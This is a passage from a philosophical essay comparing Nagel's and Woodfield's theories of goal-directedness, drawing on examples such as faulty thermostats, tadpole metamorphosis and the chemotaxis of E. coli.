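Garson points out in *Function and Teleology* that statements about functions set a norm. A kidney is supposed to filter blood even if disease prevents it from doing so. A behavioural criterion seems unable to provide such a standard, because it identifies a system's goal from what the system does or would do. If a faulty system steadily maintains the wrong state, the criterion seems to count that state as the system's goal.

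The thermostat with a welded contact is a poor example against Nagel. The room settles at 31°C, but nothing in the device responds when the room gets warmer or cooler. A better example is a thermostat whose dial has slipped by five degrees. Its owner sets it to 20°C, but it switches the heater on below 25°C and off above that. It compensates for disturbances as well as any other thermostat, and by every condition in Nagel's analysis its goal is 25°C.

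A system's behaviour shows whether it is failing to maintain its usual state or maintaining a different one. A runner who has overheated to 39°C sweats, and her temperature falls toward 37°C, the state her body is failing to maintain. A person with a fever of 39°C may shiver in a cool room, which brings the temperature back to 39°C, the state the body is now maintaining. Behaviour does not show whether the new state is a mistake, however. A fever can help the body fight an infection, but damage to the brain's temperature control might produce the same shivering at 39°C with no benefit.

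The same distinction helps with Douglas Ehring's example against Nagel. As Tugby describes it, a bird of prey has the goal of killing its prey but systematically misses and usually wounds it instead. If strange shadows spoil the bird's aim, it will kill in better light, which is evidence that killing is its goal. Striking again whenever the prey survives would also be evidence of this. But if the bird would wound its prey in any light and then fly off, nothing in its behaviour supports Ehring's claim that its goal is to kill. Defending that claim would require something else, such as the bird's desires or its evolutionary history.

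The best reply to the slipped-dial case is that the device's goal really is 25°C, but it malfunctions because it fails to perform its function, which is to keep the room at the temperature shown on the dial. This reply is harder for Nagel to accept, because he explained functions by their contribution to goals. If the device's goal is 25°C, a part that helps to hold the room there is performing its function. He could appeal to a larger system that includes the owner, who wants the room at 20°C and will turn the dial down, but this works only because the owner has a goal of her own.

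The dried-up stream and the empty mousehole count against definitions that require actual success or a signal from the target, but not against criteria based on what a system would do in other conditions. Most cases of changing one's mind don't count against these criteria either, provided the criteria require only a tendency. Impossible goals and goals that nobody acts on are counterexamples to every purely behavioural account of having a goal. The slipped dial is a counterexample only if a goal must also be the state that a system *ought* to maintain.

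## Woodfield's analysis and how it differs from Nagel's

The geometer looked for a construction that could not exist, and the man who resolved to learn Greek never opened a book. Each seems to have had a goal simply because each wanted something. In *Teleology*, Woodfield (1976) based his theory of goals on wanting. Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) summarised the book chapter by chapter in a review for a Brazilian philosophy journal. They accepted Woodfield's analysis of goals but not his analysis of functions.

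According to the review, Woodfield starts from sentences such as "The man ran to catch the train". He assumes that some such sentences are literally true and asks what must be the case for them to be true. He therefore opposes "projectionism", the view that these sentences credit things with a property they do not have.

### Externalist and internalist theories

Woodfield calls a theory externalist if it identifies goal-directed behaviour by its outward form alone. An internalist theory also sets conditions on the system's inner states, which need not be mental. For example, a theory that defines goal-directedness by negative feedback is internalist.

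Nagel's system-property view does not fit easily into either class. It is not purely behavioural, but any parts that respond in the right way are enough, and none of them has to represent the goal.

Among externalists, Woodfield mainly criticised Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and the philosopher Charles Taylor, who published *The Explanation of Behaviour* in 1964. In Woodfield's view, all three equated goal-directed behaviour with a systematic pattern of movement that converges on a final stage. He countered Braithwaite with the example of a fish that struggles in a net and never escapes. Taylor had proposed "teleological laws", generalisations that relate behaviour to the state in which it regularly ends. Woodfield replied that one could state a law of this form for a free pendulum, which tends to return to equilibrium but has no goal. He concluded that convergence on a state can be evidence that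 behaviour is directed at that state, but that being directed at it must consist in something else.

Woodfield then tried to build a better externalist theory. In its first version, a goal is an action on which plastic behaviour converges and which is also a "behavioural function", such as eating, drinking or storing food. A behavioural function has to benefit the organism, so the theory excludes the pendulum. Woodfield refined the theory at some length before rejecting it because of a counterexample. He imagined a calf with a genetic anomaly that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. He argued that sucking the tail would be the calf's goal, although it does the calf no good.

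Woodfield's objection does not depend on such a calf existing. The goals of real animals may nearly always benefit them, but Woodfield complained that the theory turns this contingent truth into a necessary one. Similarly, having a heart is not the same thing as having a kidney, even if every animal with a heart also has a kidney.

Someone could answer that the calf's goal is milk and that it has mistaken the tail for a teat. We can exclude this reading by supposing that the calf walks past the teats to reach the tail, and takes hold of it again whenever the cow flicks it away, although it has never got milk from it. This behaviour is clearly plastic, so the example counts against requiring a benefit but not against requiring plasticity. It is also a problem for Bedau, who requires that a goal be good for something, or at least that an appropriate person think it good.

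The pendulum and the calf therefore refute two externalist theories, one that requires only plasticity and one that adds a benefit, but they leave open whether some other external condition could work. The geometer provides a more general reason to appeal to internal states, since no actual or possible behaviour of hers could end in the construction she wants.

### Wanting an end and believing in a means

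Woodfield claimed no originality for the theory he adopted, which he regarded as the traditional one. It is a mentalist theory, meaning an internalist theory in which the inner states are mental. In its short form:

*S does B in order to achieve G = S does B because S wants G and believes that B will contribute to G*

In the reviewers' example, Peter takes an antibiotic in order to cure his flu. On Woodfield's analysis, he takes it because he wants to cure his flu and believes that an antibiotic will help. This belief is false, because flu is viral and antibiotics do not act on viruses. Peter will probably recover in a week or so with or without the pill. Someone who studied only the causes of his recovery would find that the pill contributed nothing, but his goal in taking it was still to cure his flu.

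The short form is too generous, as another example shows. A waiter wants to lose his job and believes that dropping a tray would get him sacked. This thought makes him so nervous that his hands shake and he drops the tray. His desire and his belief caused him to drop it, but he did not drop it in order to get sacked. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues report that counterexamples led Woodfield to add further conditions. The full analysis of Peter's case has four steps:

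1. Peter wanted to cure his flu and believed that taking an antibiotic would contribute to curing it.
2. This desire and belief started and sustained a desire to take an antibiotic.
3. The new desire combined with a belief that the moment was right.
4. Together they produced an inner state that controlled the act of taking it.

The waiter fails the fourth condition, because a tremor moved his hands and nothing controlled the movement. The third condition allows for delay. If the label tells Peter to take the pill with food, he may spend all afternoon wanting to take it but wait until supper.

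Bauer gives a reason to doubt that even human goals always require this much thought. A skier avoids trees, shifts position as the snow changes and presses harder on one ski as the slope steepens. These adjustments are purposive, but the skier does not consciously represent a goal for each of them, and trying to do so tends to go wrong. Similarly, English speakers regularly choose between "the" and "a", but few could say what the definite article is for. A defender of the traditional theory can say that the skier has unconscious intentions. Bauer remarks that an uncharitable reader would see this as merely saving the theory from clear counterexamples, but he also thinks there is a reason it seems plausible.

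Woodfield could also appeal to his fourth condition. The skier wants to get down the hill, and her small adjustments could belong to the inner state that controls how she does it, so they would not need their own desires and beliefs. This works for the descent as a whole. But it also seems true that she presses on the ski in order to stop it slipping, and Woodfield's analysis of that sentence again requires a desire and a belief.

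The reviewers had a different worry, that the notions of desire and belief may be as problematic as that of goal-directed behaviour. They thought the book did little to remove this worry, but pointed to Woodfield's later paper on the subject, *Desire, Intentional Content and Teleological Explanation* (1982). The worry resembles Tugby's objection that an intention already aims at an end. If Peter's behaviour is directed at a cure because he wants one, we still have to explain how his desire comes to be a desire for a cure.

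Many philosophers would say that to want something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This account fits Peter, whose pill would help if antibiotics cured flu. But such a disposition is very like striving and plasticity, because it tends toward one end and adapts to what the person believes about the circumstances. Woodfield could not accept this account of desire and also hold that striving and plasticity are only signs of a goal.

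In his last chapter Woodfield took another approach and paraphrased "S wants P" as "S believes that P is good". This helped him argue that all teleological explanations share one theme, that something happens because it is good or because somebody believes it is. On this view, a heart beats because circulating the blood is good for the animal, and Peter takes the pill because he thinks a cure would be good. But people want things they believe are bad for them, such as cigarettes, so Woodfield had to give "good" and "believes" special senses.

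Lowell Nissen attacked this step in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology* (published online in 2022). He argued that being good and appearing good differ, and that "good" means "beneficial" when Woodfield analyses biological functions but "desired" when he analyses purposes. He added that substituting "desired" for "good" makes the analysis of purposes incoherent. One reason to think so is that a smoker's belief that she desires a cigarette is not the same state as her desire for one. The reviewers make the related point that a suicidal person's death would count as good in the sense of "desired", although Woodfield's account of functions treats survival as the good. The common theme therefore seems to depend on an ambiguity in the word "good". Woodfield's earlier analysis, which uses "wants" instead, does not have this problem.

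### The broader concept

Woodfield distinguished two concepts of goal-directedness, because an analysis that required desires and beliefs would exclude plants, simple animals and all machines. According to Okasha, our "core concept" involves wanting to achieve a goal, while a "broader concept" applies to any process that results from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. Woodfield also allowed for inner states analogous to beliefs.

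How much the broader concept covers depends on what counts as "suitably analogous". A person's desire for her keys can make her search for them even if they are at the bottom of a river. The desire combines with her beliefs, so she looks in the car if she thinks she left them there. It usually ends when she finds them. An inner state could resemble her desire in all of these respects, some of them or hardly any.

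A thermostat has something like a desire, the setting of its dial, and something like a belief, the bend of its strip. The dial stays at 20°C whether or not the room is at 20°C, while the bend varies with the temperature. Neither state alone determines what the heater does. If the strip registers 19°C, the heater runs with the dial at 20°C but not at 18°C. Similarly, a belief that it is raining leads one person to stay in and another to go out, depending on what they want. The resemblance is limited, because the thermostat cannot try a different means if the heater fails and has no other goals to weigh against warmth.

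Woodfield was willing to say that thermostats and other simple self-regulating devices are not goal-directed. He thought people find it natural to say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature constant partly because somebody built it to do that, and they project the builder's purpose onto the device. He therefore accepted projectionism about thermostats but rejected it as a general theory.

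This explanation fits an ordinary thermostat well enough, but not one that came together by accident. If such a device kept a cave at a steady temperature, many people would still be inclined to say it had a goal, even though there would be no builder whose purpose they could be projecting. Woodfield could reply that they are thinking of thermostats that people built. Either way, one would have to judge the accidental thermostat by its own inner states.

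Woodfield also rejected the theory that having a goal is just being controlled by negative feedback. He argued that feedback explains how a system has to control its behaviour to reach a goal, but not what it is to have one. He again used the example of the fish in the net. Its thrashing is directed at escape, but there is no continuous feedback, because information from its senses does not control every movement.

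### Evidence of a goal or part of having one

For Woodfield, striving and plasticity are evidence of a goal, much as a rash is evidence of measles. Suppose a woman goes through ten places in her house and stops after looking in the one where her keys are. If she was looking for her keys, she would almost certainly have stopped there, but if she was tidying and equally likely to stop after any of the ten, the chance would be one in ten. Her stopping there is therefore about ten times as probable if she was looking for the keys. If the same thing happens the next morning with the keys somewhere else, the two observations together are about a hundred times as probable if she was looking for the keys both times than if she was tidying.

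The evidence is strong but could still mislead. Perhaps her purse was beside the keys both times, and she wanted the purse. For Woodfield, the purse would then have been her goal because she wanted it, however well her movements fitted a search for keys. On Nagel's analysis, plasticity and persistence are part of what being goal-directed is, rather than evidence of a further inner state.

Woodfield's position is harder to maintain for the broader concept. People can say what they want, so their behaviour is not the only evidence of their desires. A fish cannot, so a biologist who wants to know whether some state in its nervous system is analogous to wanting would naturally look at what the state does. If the state makes the fish head for one place from many starting points and choose its route according to what it senses, it has the effects a desire would have. But then producing striving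 and plasticity is part of what makes the state analogous to a desire, and so part of what it is for the fish to have a goal.

Woodfield could avoid this result by requiring a closer resemblance. He might say that the state has to represent an end, and that it could do so in a paralysed fish. Striving and plasticity would then still be only evidence of goal-directedness, but fewer systems would qualify as goal-directed. He would also have to explain what it means for a simple animal's inner state to represent something.

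Bauer reverses this order even for people. He thinks behaviour is purposive because it is sensitive to its own success and failure. In his view, the idea that purposes require representations seems plausible because something that can represent its goal and its circumstances, and reason about them, is the kind of thing that could adjust when an act fails. Desires and beliefs would then be one way of achieving this sensitivity, and there might be others. This account fits the skier, who corrects each slip without thinking about it. It also fits the geometer, who goes back to work when somebody finds a mistake in her drawing, although no drawing could succeed. It fits the man who forgot about learning Greek less well, because he did nothing that could succeed or fail. He had a goal only in the sense that he wanted something, which is the sense that Woodfield's core concept captures.

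### How to classify Woodfield

It is partly right to classify Woodfield with Nagel, since both offered criteria wide enough to include things without minds, and partly right to classify him as Nagel's opponent, since Nagel put him under the intentional view.

Nagel and Woodfield both wanted to cover more than human action. Okasha reports that Nagel approved of Sommerhoff's aim of finding one account for people with purposes, living things that cannot have intentions, and inanimate systems. Woodfield's broader concept has a similar scope in principle, since the phrase "analogous to wanting" does not restrict it to minds. But he did not use it to include everything that Nagel did. Nagel concluded that a steam engine with a Watt governor is goal-directed, while Woodfield doubted that a thermostat is.

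They also disagreed about what makes something goal-directed. For Nagel, a woman's search for her keys and the regulation of water in her blood would be goal-directed for the same reason, because each compensates for whatever threatens to prevent its end. For Woodfield, the search is goal-directed because she wants the keys, and anything without desires qualifies only by resembling someone who wants something. Nagel's classification is therefore the more accurate of the two, because Woodfield's theory, like the intentional view as Nagel described it, takes an intelligent agent's conscious pursuit of an end as its paradigm.

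Nagel's approach is also more reductive. Tugby describes him as an early advocate of the idea that scientists can use teleological language but could in principle do without it. Woodfield's analysis replaces the phrase "in order to" with "wants" and "believes". These words also describe states directed at something, so the analysis doesn't eliminate directedness unless it comes with a further account of desire.

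The classification would change if "suitably analogous" meant only "has the same effects on behaviour as a desire". Woodfield's broader concept would then apply to any system whose inner organisation produces plastic and persistent behaviour, and it would differ little from the system-property view.

### The tadpole

Nagel stated his main objection to the broader concept in *Goal-directed processes in biology* (1977), the published version of his first Dewey Lecture. He regarded a tadpole's development into a frog as a genuine goal-directed process. Woodfield's theory therefore implies that some inner state of the tadpole is analogous to wanting to be a frog. Nagel supposed that this state would perhaps be "a complex subsystem of genetic materials in the tadpole" (quoted by Okasha), and he saw no useful sense in which such a thing resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha thinks this objection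 is strong, since the development of an animal's body is not much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal.

The details of metamorphosis support him. The woman's desire for her keys is about the keys, begins when she notices they are missing and ends when she finds them. The tadpole's genes help to determine that it will become a frog and not a newt, but they are present from the egg through to the adult frog. Thyroid hormone fits the timing better, because its level rises during metamorphosis and falls afterwards. But the hormone does not specify a frog, since people have it too. In the tadpole, the genes are specific to the end and the hormone has roughly the right duration, whereas the woman's desire has both features.

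Woodfield analysed functions separately from goals, so he could reply that the tadpole's development has a function but no goal. The tadpole's tail would shrink in order to suit the animal to life on land, just as a heart beats in order to circulate the blood. In his analysis, both statements would mean that the process occurs because it contributes to something good for the animal, which requires nothing like a desire. This reply is attractive because it explains why "in order to" seems appropriate.

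The first problem with Woodfield's analysis is that it conflicts with many biologists' views of development. Mayr listed the development of the individual organism among clearly goal-directed processes, and Russell held that an organism strives to reach its completed form. Woodfield's defenders could accept this conflict, because Nagel assumed without argument that the tadpole's development is goal-directed.

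The second cost is more serious. Some development compensates for disturbances, and calling it functional does not capture this. The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues produced tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other facial organs were in the wrong places. During metamorphosis, many of these organs moved along paths that they do not take in normal tadpoles, and most of the resulting frogs had largely normal faces. An antler has a function too, but it does not move to the right place on a stag's head if somebody attaches it to the wrong one. Plasticity and persistence distinguish these cases, and anyone who denies that the tadpole has a goal still needs some term for the difference. (The capacity has limits. A tadpole without a thyroid gland does not find another way to become a frog, but goes on growing as a tadpole.)

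The other reply is that the analogy can be looser than Nagel supposed. It may be enough for the inner state to exist before the end does, specify that end and respond to information about the circumstances, even if it doesn't feel like a desire or belong to a mind. Some tadpoles seem to have a state like this. When a pond begins to dry up, spadefoot toad tadpoles release stress hormones that speed up their metamorphosis, so they leave the water sooner and at a smaller size. One could compare their genes to a desire and the hormonal signal to a belief that time is short.

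If the analogy is this loose, however, it is hard to see how Woodfield could exclude thermostats. A thermostat's dial specifies a temperature and its bent strip carries information about the room, and both are easier to identify than the corresponding states in a tadpole. He would therefore have to give up his doubts about simple devices. His theory would also be close to Mayr's, because an inner state that exists beforehand and specifies an endpoint is much the same as a program. Nagel's example of the knee-jerk reflex, which has a program but apparently no goal, would then be a problem for Woodfield too. He could exclude the reflex by requiring the state to produce plastic and persistent behaviour, but he would then be relying on Nagel's criteria.

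The first reply is better for Woodfield, because it leaves his analysis of goals intact and uses a distinction he already had. But using it means accepting that his theory is not the general account of goal-directed processes that Nagel was looking for. Okasha suggests that Woodfield's view may still have a defensible implication, that talk of goals in biology is partly anthropomorphic. If so, biologists who attribute goals to tadpoles may be describing a real pattern in terms better suited to people.

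### Four verdicts compared

The two theories agree most easily about people. If the woman's keys are at the bottom of a river, Woodfield can still say that she is looking for them because she wants them, whereas Nagel has to appeal to what would happen if the keys were in the house.

A guided missile is closer to a goal-directed agent than a thermostat is, because it changes course in response to its target's movements. People also build missiles for a purpose, so Woodfield's explanation of the thermostat could apply to them.

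The regulation of water in the blood is connected with a real desire. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain makes a person thirsty and signals the kidneys to retain water. But a thirsty person wants a drink. She need not want her blood to have any particular water content, and she may never have heard of the 90 per cent figure.

Nagel treated the blood and the tadpole as clear cases. His verdicts on the woman and the missile are inferences from his criteria. Woodfield's verdict on the woman follows directly from his core concept, while his other verdicts are inferences from his analysis and his doubts about thermostats.

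| Case | Nagel | Woodfield |
|---|---|---|
| A person searching for lost keys | Goal-directed. She can find the keys by various routes, and she adjusts her search when something gets in the way. | Goal-directed in the core sense. She wants the keys and believes that looking in certain places will help her to find them. |
| A guided missile | Goal-directed. Its steering compensates for the target's turns, and the two are linked only because of how the missile is built. | Not goal-directed in the core sense, and doubtful in the broader sense. Its inner states are only a little like desires and beliefs, and people may be projecting its designer's purpose onto it. |
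| The regulation of water in the blood | Goal-directed. The kidneys and muscles offset changes that would otherwise take the water content away from 90 per cent. | Probably not goal-directed in either sense. Thirst is a desire for a drink, and nothing in the kidneys or muscles is much like wanting a certain water content. The process has a function. |
| A tadpole developing into a frog | Goal-directed. Nagel takes this as given, and the development does compensate for some disturbances. | Not goal-directed in the core sense, and goal-directed in the broader sense only if the analogy with wanting is very loose. Otherwise the development has a function but no goal. |

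## Why a bacterium counts as goal-directed

Nagel and Woodfield disagreed about the tadpole, which has muscles, eyes and a brain. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is a single cell about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims toward some chemicals and away from others, which biologists call chemotaxis. Biologists understand the mechanism unusually well, so one can check the criteria against the cell's parts as well as its movement.

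### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella, each with its own motor. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella push the cell forward in a nearly straight line, called a run. When one or more of the motors turn clockwise, the cell tumbles on the spot and then sets off in a new direction.

In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published measurements of single swimming cells, made with a microscope that followed each cell automatically. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces a track in which a normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres per second, or about ten body lengths. In another track, a mutant incapable of chemotaxis swam faster, at 31.3 micrometres per second, but made only one run in 7.2 seconds.

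Berg and Brown's normal cells ran for 0.86 seconds on average, tumbled for 0.14 seconds and swam at about 14 micrometres per second. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* reports on 2,551 cells of the same strain, tracked for nearly four hours in total. Their runs typically lasted 0.64 seconds and their tumbles 0.19 seconds, but their mean speed was 40 micrometres per second. The paper attributes the higher speed to differences in the cells' growth conditions or swimming medium, and notes that the older microscope could not keep up with the fastest cells. A tumble turned the cells by 57 degrees on average, compared with 68 degrees in 1972. The average would be 90 degrees if tumbles completely randomized direction, so the cells keep some of their heading.

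The cell does not turn toward the food. It can only change how long it goes on in the direction it already has, and it runs for longer when conditions are improving. Suppose a cell moves along a line at 20 micrometres per second and each tumble is equally likely to send it either way. If runs toward the higher concentration last 1.2 seconds on average and runs away from it last 0.9 seconds, then, ignoring the time spent tumbling, the cell's average progress is:

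*20 × (1.2 − 0.9) / (1.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.9 micrometres per second*

At that rate the bacterium moves a millimetre up the gradient in about six minutes, although it swims down the gradient 43 per cent of the time.

### Comparing the present with the recent past

To extend the right runs, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that it does this by comparing concentrations at two times, rather than at its front and back ends. They suddenly mixed bacteria into a stronger solution of an attractant, so that the concentration rose everywhere at once. Although there was no gradient, the cells swam smoothly for a while, as they do when they are heading up one. Hazelbauer (2012), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, counts this study and Berg and Brown's as the basis for understanding how the cells navigate.

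The response has four steps:

1. An attractant binds to receptors in the cell's membrane. Different receptors detect serine and aspartate, which are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.
2. The binding makes an enzyme called CheA, which is attached to the receptors, less active.
3. CheA adds phosphate to a protein called CheY, so the cell now contains less CheY with phosphate.
4. CheY with phosphate makes the motors turn clockwise. With less of it, the cell tumbles less often.

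Without a further mechanism, a cell in a rich medium would keep tumbling less. But another enzyme, CheR, attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again. A third enzyme, CheB, removes them. According to *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the receptors change CheA's activity in less than a tenth of a second, while the methyl groups take about one to thirty seconds to catch up. Hazelbauer puts the difference at about four seconds and calls it a molecular memory. The attractant on the receptors reflects the current concentration, while the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds earlier. CheA is therefore less active than usual only while the concentration is rising, because the methyl groups then lag behind it.

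A bacterium must compare the current concentration with earlier ones to gather in rich areas. Suppose a cell swam at a constant speed and tumbled less wherever the concentration was high, whether or not it had been rising. In a rich area it would make long runs in every direction, so it would leave as readily as it arrived. A population of such cells would end up spread evenly through the dish.

### Is a biased random walk striving?

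Striving requires only a non-random tendency, which can be made up of random steps. A loaded die is unpredictable on any one throw but still favours one face. Chemotaxis in *E. coli* can meet this requirement even though the direction a cell takes after a tumble is largely a matter of chance, because the time at which each run ends depends on whether the cell has been heading up the gradient.

In Lee and McShea's recordings, only about 52 per cent of moves went toward the higher concentration, a bias too slight to notice in one cell over a few seconds. Observers also have to check that the bias comes from the cell, because a current could carry dead bacteria toward the food just as reliably.

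John Armstrong, a student of the biochemist Julius Adler, placed bacteria in the middle of a plate of soft agar, a jelly with water channels wide enough for them to swim through. As Hazelbauer describes the experiment, the multiplying cells ate the serine around them first and then the aspartate, which left more of each further out. Most of the cells followed these gradients outward in two rings. Armstrong took cells that had stayed in the middle, put them on a new plate and repeated the procedure several times. Among them he found mutants that could swim but did not respond to any attractant or repellent. These mutants serve as a control. They had the same food as the normal cells and working flagella, so the ability to swim cannot by itself explain why the normal cells moved outward.

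### What the cell can cope with

A cell can start anywhere in the gradient, facing any direction, and its path is different every time. It also doesn't need a particular concentration. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (Hansen, Endres and Wingreen, 2008) models how the receptors remain sensitive to small relative changes over several orders of magnitude of concentration. The methyl groups make this possible by cancelling the effect of a steady background.

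Water molecules continually knock the cell off course during a run. If they turn it down the gradient, the concentration falls, the cell stops extending the run, and the next tumble gives it another chance to head up the gradient. Tumbling also helps the cell get around solid obstacles. Mutants that never tumble do badly in agar because they swim into dead ends and stay there, whereas a normal cell soon tumbles and points in another direction.

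The cell copes with obstacles only on a small scale. Suppose a sheet that lets serine through but not bacteria is bent into a pocket several millimetres deep, with its closed end toward the source. A cell that swims into the pocket can get out only by going down the gradient for several millimetres, and whenever it turns back toward the source, it tends to swim longer before changing direction. It might escape eventually, but a rat in a similar pocket would escape much sooner. By the measure of the earlier square of paths, the bacterium is plastic but not very good at detours.

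Obstacles can also be internal. Genetically identical bacteria contain different amounts of each protein, and Kollmann, Løvdok and colleagues (2005) measured this variation for the chemotaxis system in *Design principles of a bacterial signalling network*. If resetting the comparison required exact amounts of CheR and CheB, many cells could not do it.

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that does not need exact amounts. In their model, CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors, while CheR adds them regardless. In a simplified form, if *m* is the number of methyl groups and *A* is the receptors' activity, then:

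*rate of change of m = r − bA*

Here *r* depends on the amount of CheR and *b* on the amount of CheB. The number of methyl groups stops changing when *A = r/b*, which does not depend on the concentration of attractant. If *r* = 1 and *b* = 4, the resting activity is 0.25. If a dose of attractant then cuts the activity to 0.05, CheR adds methyl groups at a rate of 1 and CheB removes them at a rate of only 0.2. Methyl groups build up and raise the activity until it is back at 0.25. If the cell makes twice as much CheR, the resting activity becomes 0.5, and the activity still returns to that level after a dose of attractant.

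Uri Alon and colleagues tested the proposal in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999). They engineered bacteria to make different amounts of CheR, over a range of about fifty-fold. They added a large dose of aspartate and compared how often the cells tumbled before the dose and after adapting to it. Cells with more CheR tumbled more often at rest and adapted faster, but at every CheR level the frequency of tumbling returned to nearly its earlier value. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues identified the mechanism as one that engineers often use, in which the correction keeps accumulating as long as there is any error.

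This is good evidence that the cell compensates internally, but Alon and colleagues measured whether tumbling returned to normal, not whether the bacteria reached anything. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* points out that the resting activity and the speed of adaptation also affect how well bacteria find food, and neither is robust in *E. coli*. A cell with far too much CheR might therefore adapt perfectly and still climb gradients poorly.

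Adaptation also has limits. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* reports that adaptation takes a few seconds after a small change but around ten minutes after a large dose of aspartate. For some attractants, such as serine, it is not exact. Each receptor has only four or five sites for methyl groups, so a strong enough attractant can fill them all. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* reports that adaptation becomes less exact as the concentration of attractant rises, and suggests that this may keep the cells from gathering where amino acids are concentrated enough to be toxic.

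### The chemical, food or survival

The criteria require a particular end. When *E. coli* swims toward galactose, a sugar it can live on, the candidates include approaching the chemical, finding food and improving its chance of survival. Before the late 1960s, biologists often thought that bacteria responded to the benefit a compound gave them. In a 1969 paper, Adler tested whether they would respond to chemicals without that benefit. He offered bacteria close relatives of galactose that they could not metabolise, and he also tested mutants that could not metabolise galactose itself or even take it up efficiently. According to Hazelbauer, then a student in Adler's laboratory, the bacteria still responded to the chemicals.

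Hazelbauer, Mesibov and Adler (1969), in *Escherichia coli Mutants Defective in Chemotaxis Toward Specific Chemicals*, found the opposite combination in a mutant that took up and metabolized serine as normal bacteria do but was only weakly attracted to it. The mutant could still benefit from serine, but this benefit had little effect on where it went.

Not all bacteria work like this. Alanine, another amino acid, attracts the bacterium *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*. In *Chemotactic signalling in Rhodobacter sphaeroides requires metabolism of attractants*, Poole, Smith and Armitage tested the bacterium with a similar compound that the cell takes in by the same route but cannot metabolise. The bacteria did not respond.

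| Cell and chemical | Can the cell metabolise it? | Does the cell swim toward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal *E. coli*, galactose | Yes | Yes |
| Normal *E. coli*, certain relatives of galactose | No | Yes |
| Mutant *E. coli* unable to metabolise galactose, galactose | No | Yes |
| Mutant *E. coli* with poor attraction to serine, serine | Yes | Only weakly |
| *R. sphaeroides*, alanine | Yes | Yes |
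| *R. sphaeroides*, a similar compound | No | No |

For *E. coli*, the goal in these experiments is the chemical, and getting food is the function of pursuing it. Wright drew the same distinction with his plankton example, but the evidence is better here because Adler could break the link between the chemical and food in the laboratory. For *R. sphaeroides*, the goal seems closer to food, because a chemical must take part in its metabolism to attract it. Two bacteria can therefore approach a nutrient in much the same way but have different goals.

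It seems reasonable to treat a place rich in the chemical as the cell's end and rising concentration as its evidence. In a real gradient, the position of the chemical determines where the cells gather, and if someone moves the source, the cells move too. One could say instead that the cell seeks whatever fits its binding protein, since relatives of galactose attract *E. coli* by fitting the same protein as galactose. One could also say that it seeks only a rise in binding, since Macnab and Koshland's bacteria swam smoothly in a solution that was the same everywhere, but those cells soon went back to tumbling.

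Survival is harder to defend as the goal, because *E. coli* would presumably swim toward serine laced with an antibiotic it cannot detect. Still, the cell responds to the mix of chemicals around it. It also swims away from alcohols and fatty acids, according to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*, and when it meets attractants and repellents together, their effects combine into a single change in tumbling.

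This fits a proposal in *Agency in the Natural World* by Pollon (2019), who studied a swimming alga and a small freshwater crustacean. He argues that such organisms use several senses to find the best overall place, trading one need against another, and he calls this "utopic behaviour". The description suits *E. coli* as long as "best" means best as measured by its receptors, because a cell in one of Adler's experiments could end up among molecules useless to it.

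### The argument from the criteria

One can now set out the case for calling *E. coli* goal-directed:

1. If a system has a non-random tendency toward a particular end and compensates for obstacles on the way, it is goal-directed.
2. *E. coli* has a non-random tendency toward places rich in certain chemicals.
3. It compensates for at least some of what would keep it from those places.
4. Therefore *E. coli* is goal-directed.

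The argument does not rely on nervous systems, learning or representation, so a bacterium's lack of a brain is not by itself an objection. The argument also does not depend on the bacterium being an organism. Fulda gives the example of a neutrophil, a white blood cell that chases bacteria through the body it belongs to. The neutrophil counts as goal-directed on the same grounds, although its behavior serves the body's health rather than the cell's own nourishment.

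Anyone who disputes that a bacterium is goal-directed has to reject one of the three premises. The second is empirical, and Lee and McShea's counts and Armstrong's mutants make it hard to deny.

A bacterium corrects its course even though each tumble turns it in a random direction. A tumble may leave the cell pointing further from the food than before, but the cell tumbles again sooner when it is going the wrong way than when it is going the right way, and that difference moves it up the gradient. Someone might deny that this is correction, since the cell doesn't choose its new direction. But people search in a similar way when they play "hotter, colder". A blindfolded child who hears "colder" may turn in a useless direction several times before hearing "hotter", and she is clearly looking for the prize the whole time.

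A bacterium's motors run on a flow of protons across its membrane, and a gradient of serine only affects which way they turn. As with the steam engine's governor, the correction has its own supply of energy. The marble in the bowl is different because the slope itself pushes it down, so comparing the cell with the marble is not a good reason to deny the third premise.

Anyone who still thinks it absurd for a bacterium to have a goal must reject the first premise, that striving and plasticity are enough, and name something else that a goal requires. Several philosophers and psychologists have proposed stricter criteria that would exclude bacteria. But they can't defend these criteria by pointing out that *E. coli* is simple, because the first premise sets no minimum complexity. They need an independent reason to think that what bacteria lack matters to having a goal.

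The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. It does not follow that a bacterium wants serine, or that anything matters to it.

### The verdicts of Nagel and Woodfield

*E. coli* fits Nagel's analysis in two ways, with two different goal states. The closer fit is inside the cell, where the goal state *G* is the receptors' normal level of activity. A rise in serine takes the cell out of *G*, and the receptors' methyl groups then change in a way that brings it back. The amount of attractant and the number of methyl groups are independent in Nagel's sense, because a receptor can have a great deal of attractant and few methyl groups just after a rise, and only the cell's enzymes adjust the methyl groups to match the attractant. By Nagel's criteria, the system of receptors and enzymes therefore has the goal of keeping its activity at the normal level.

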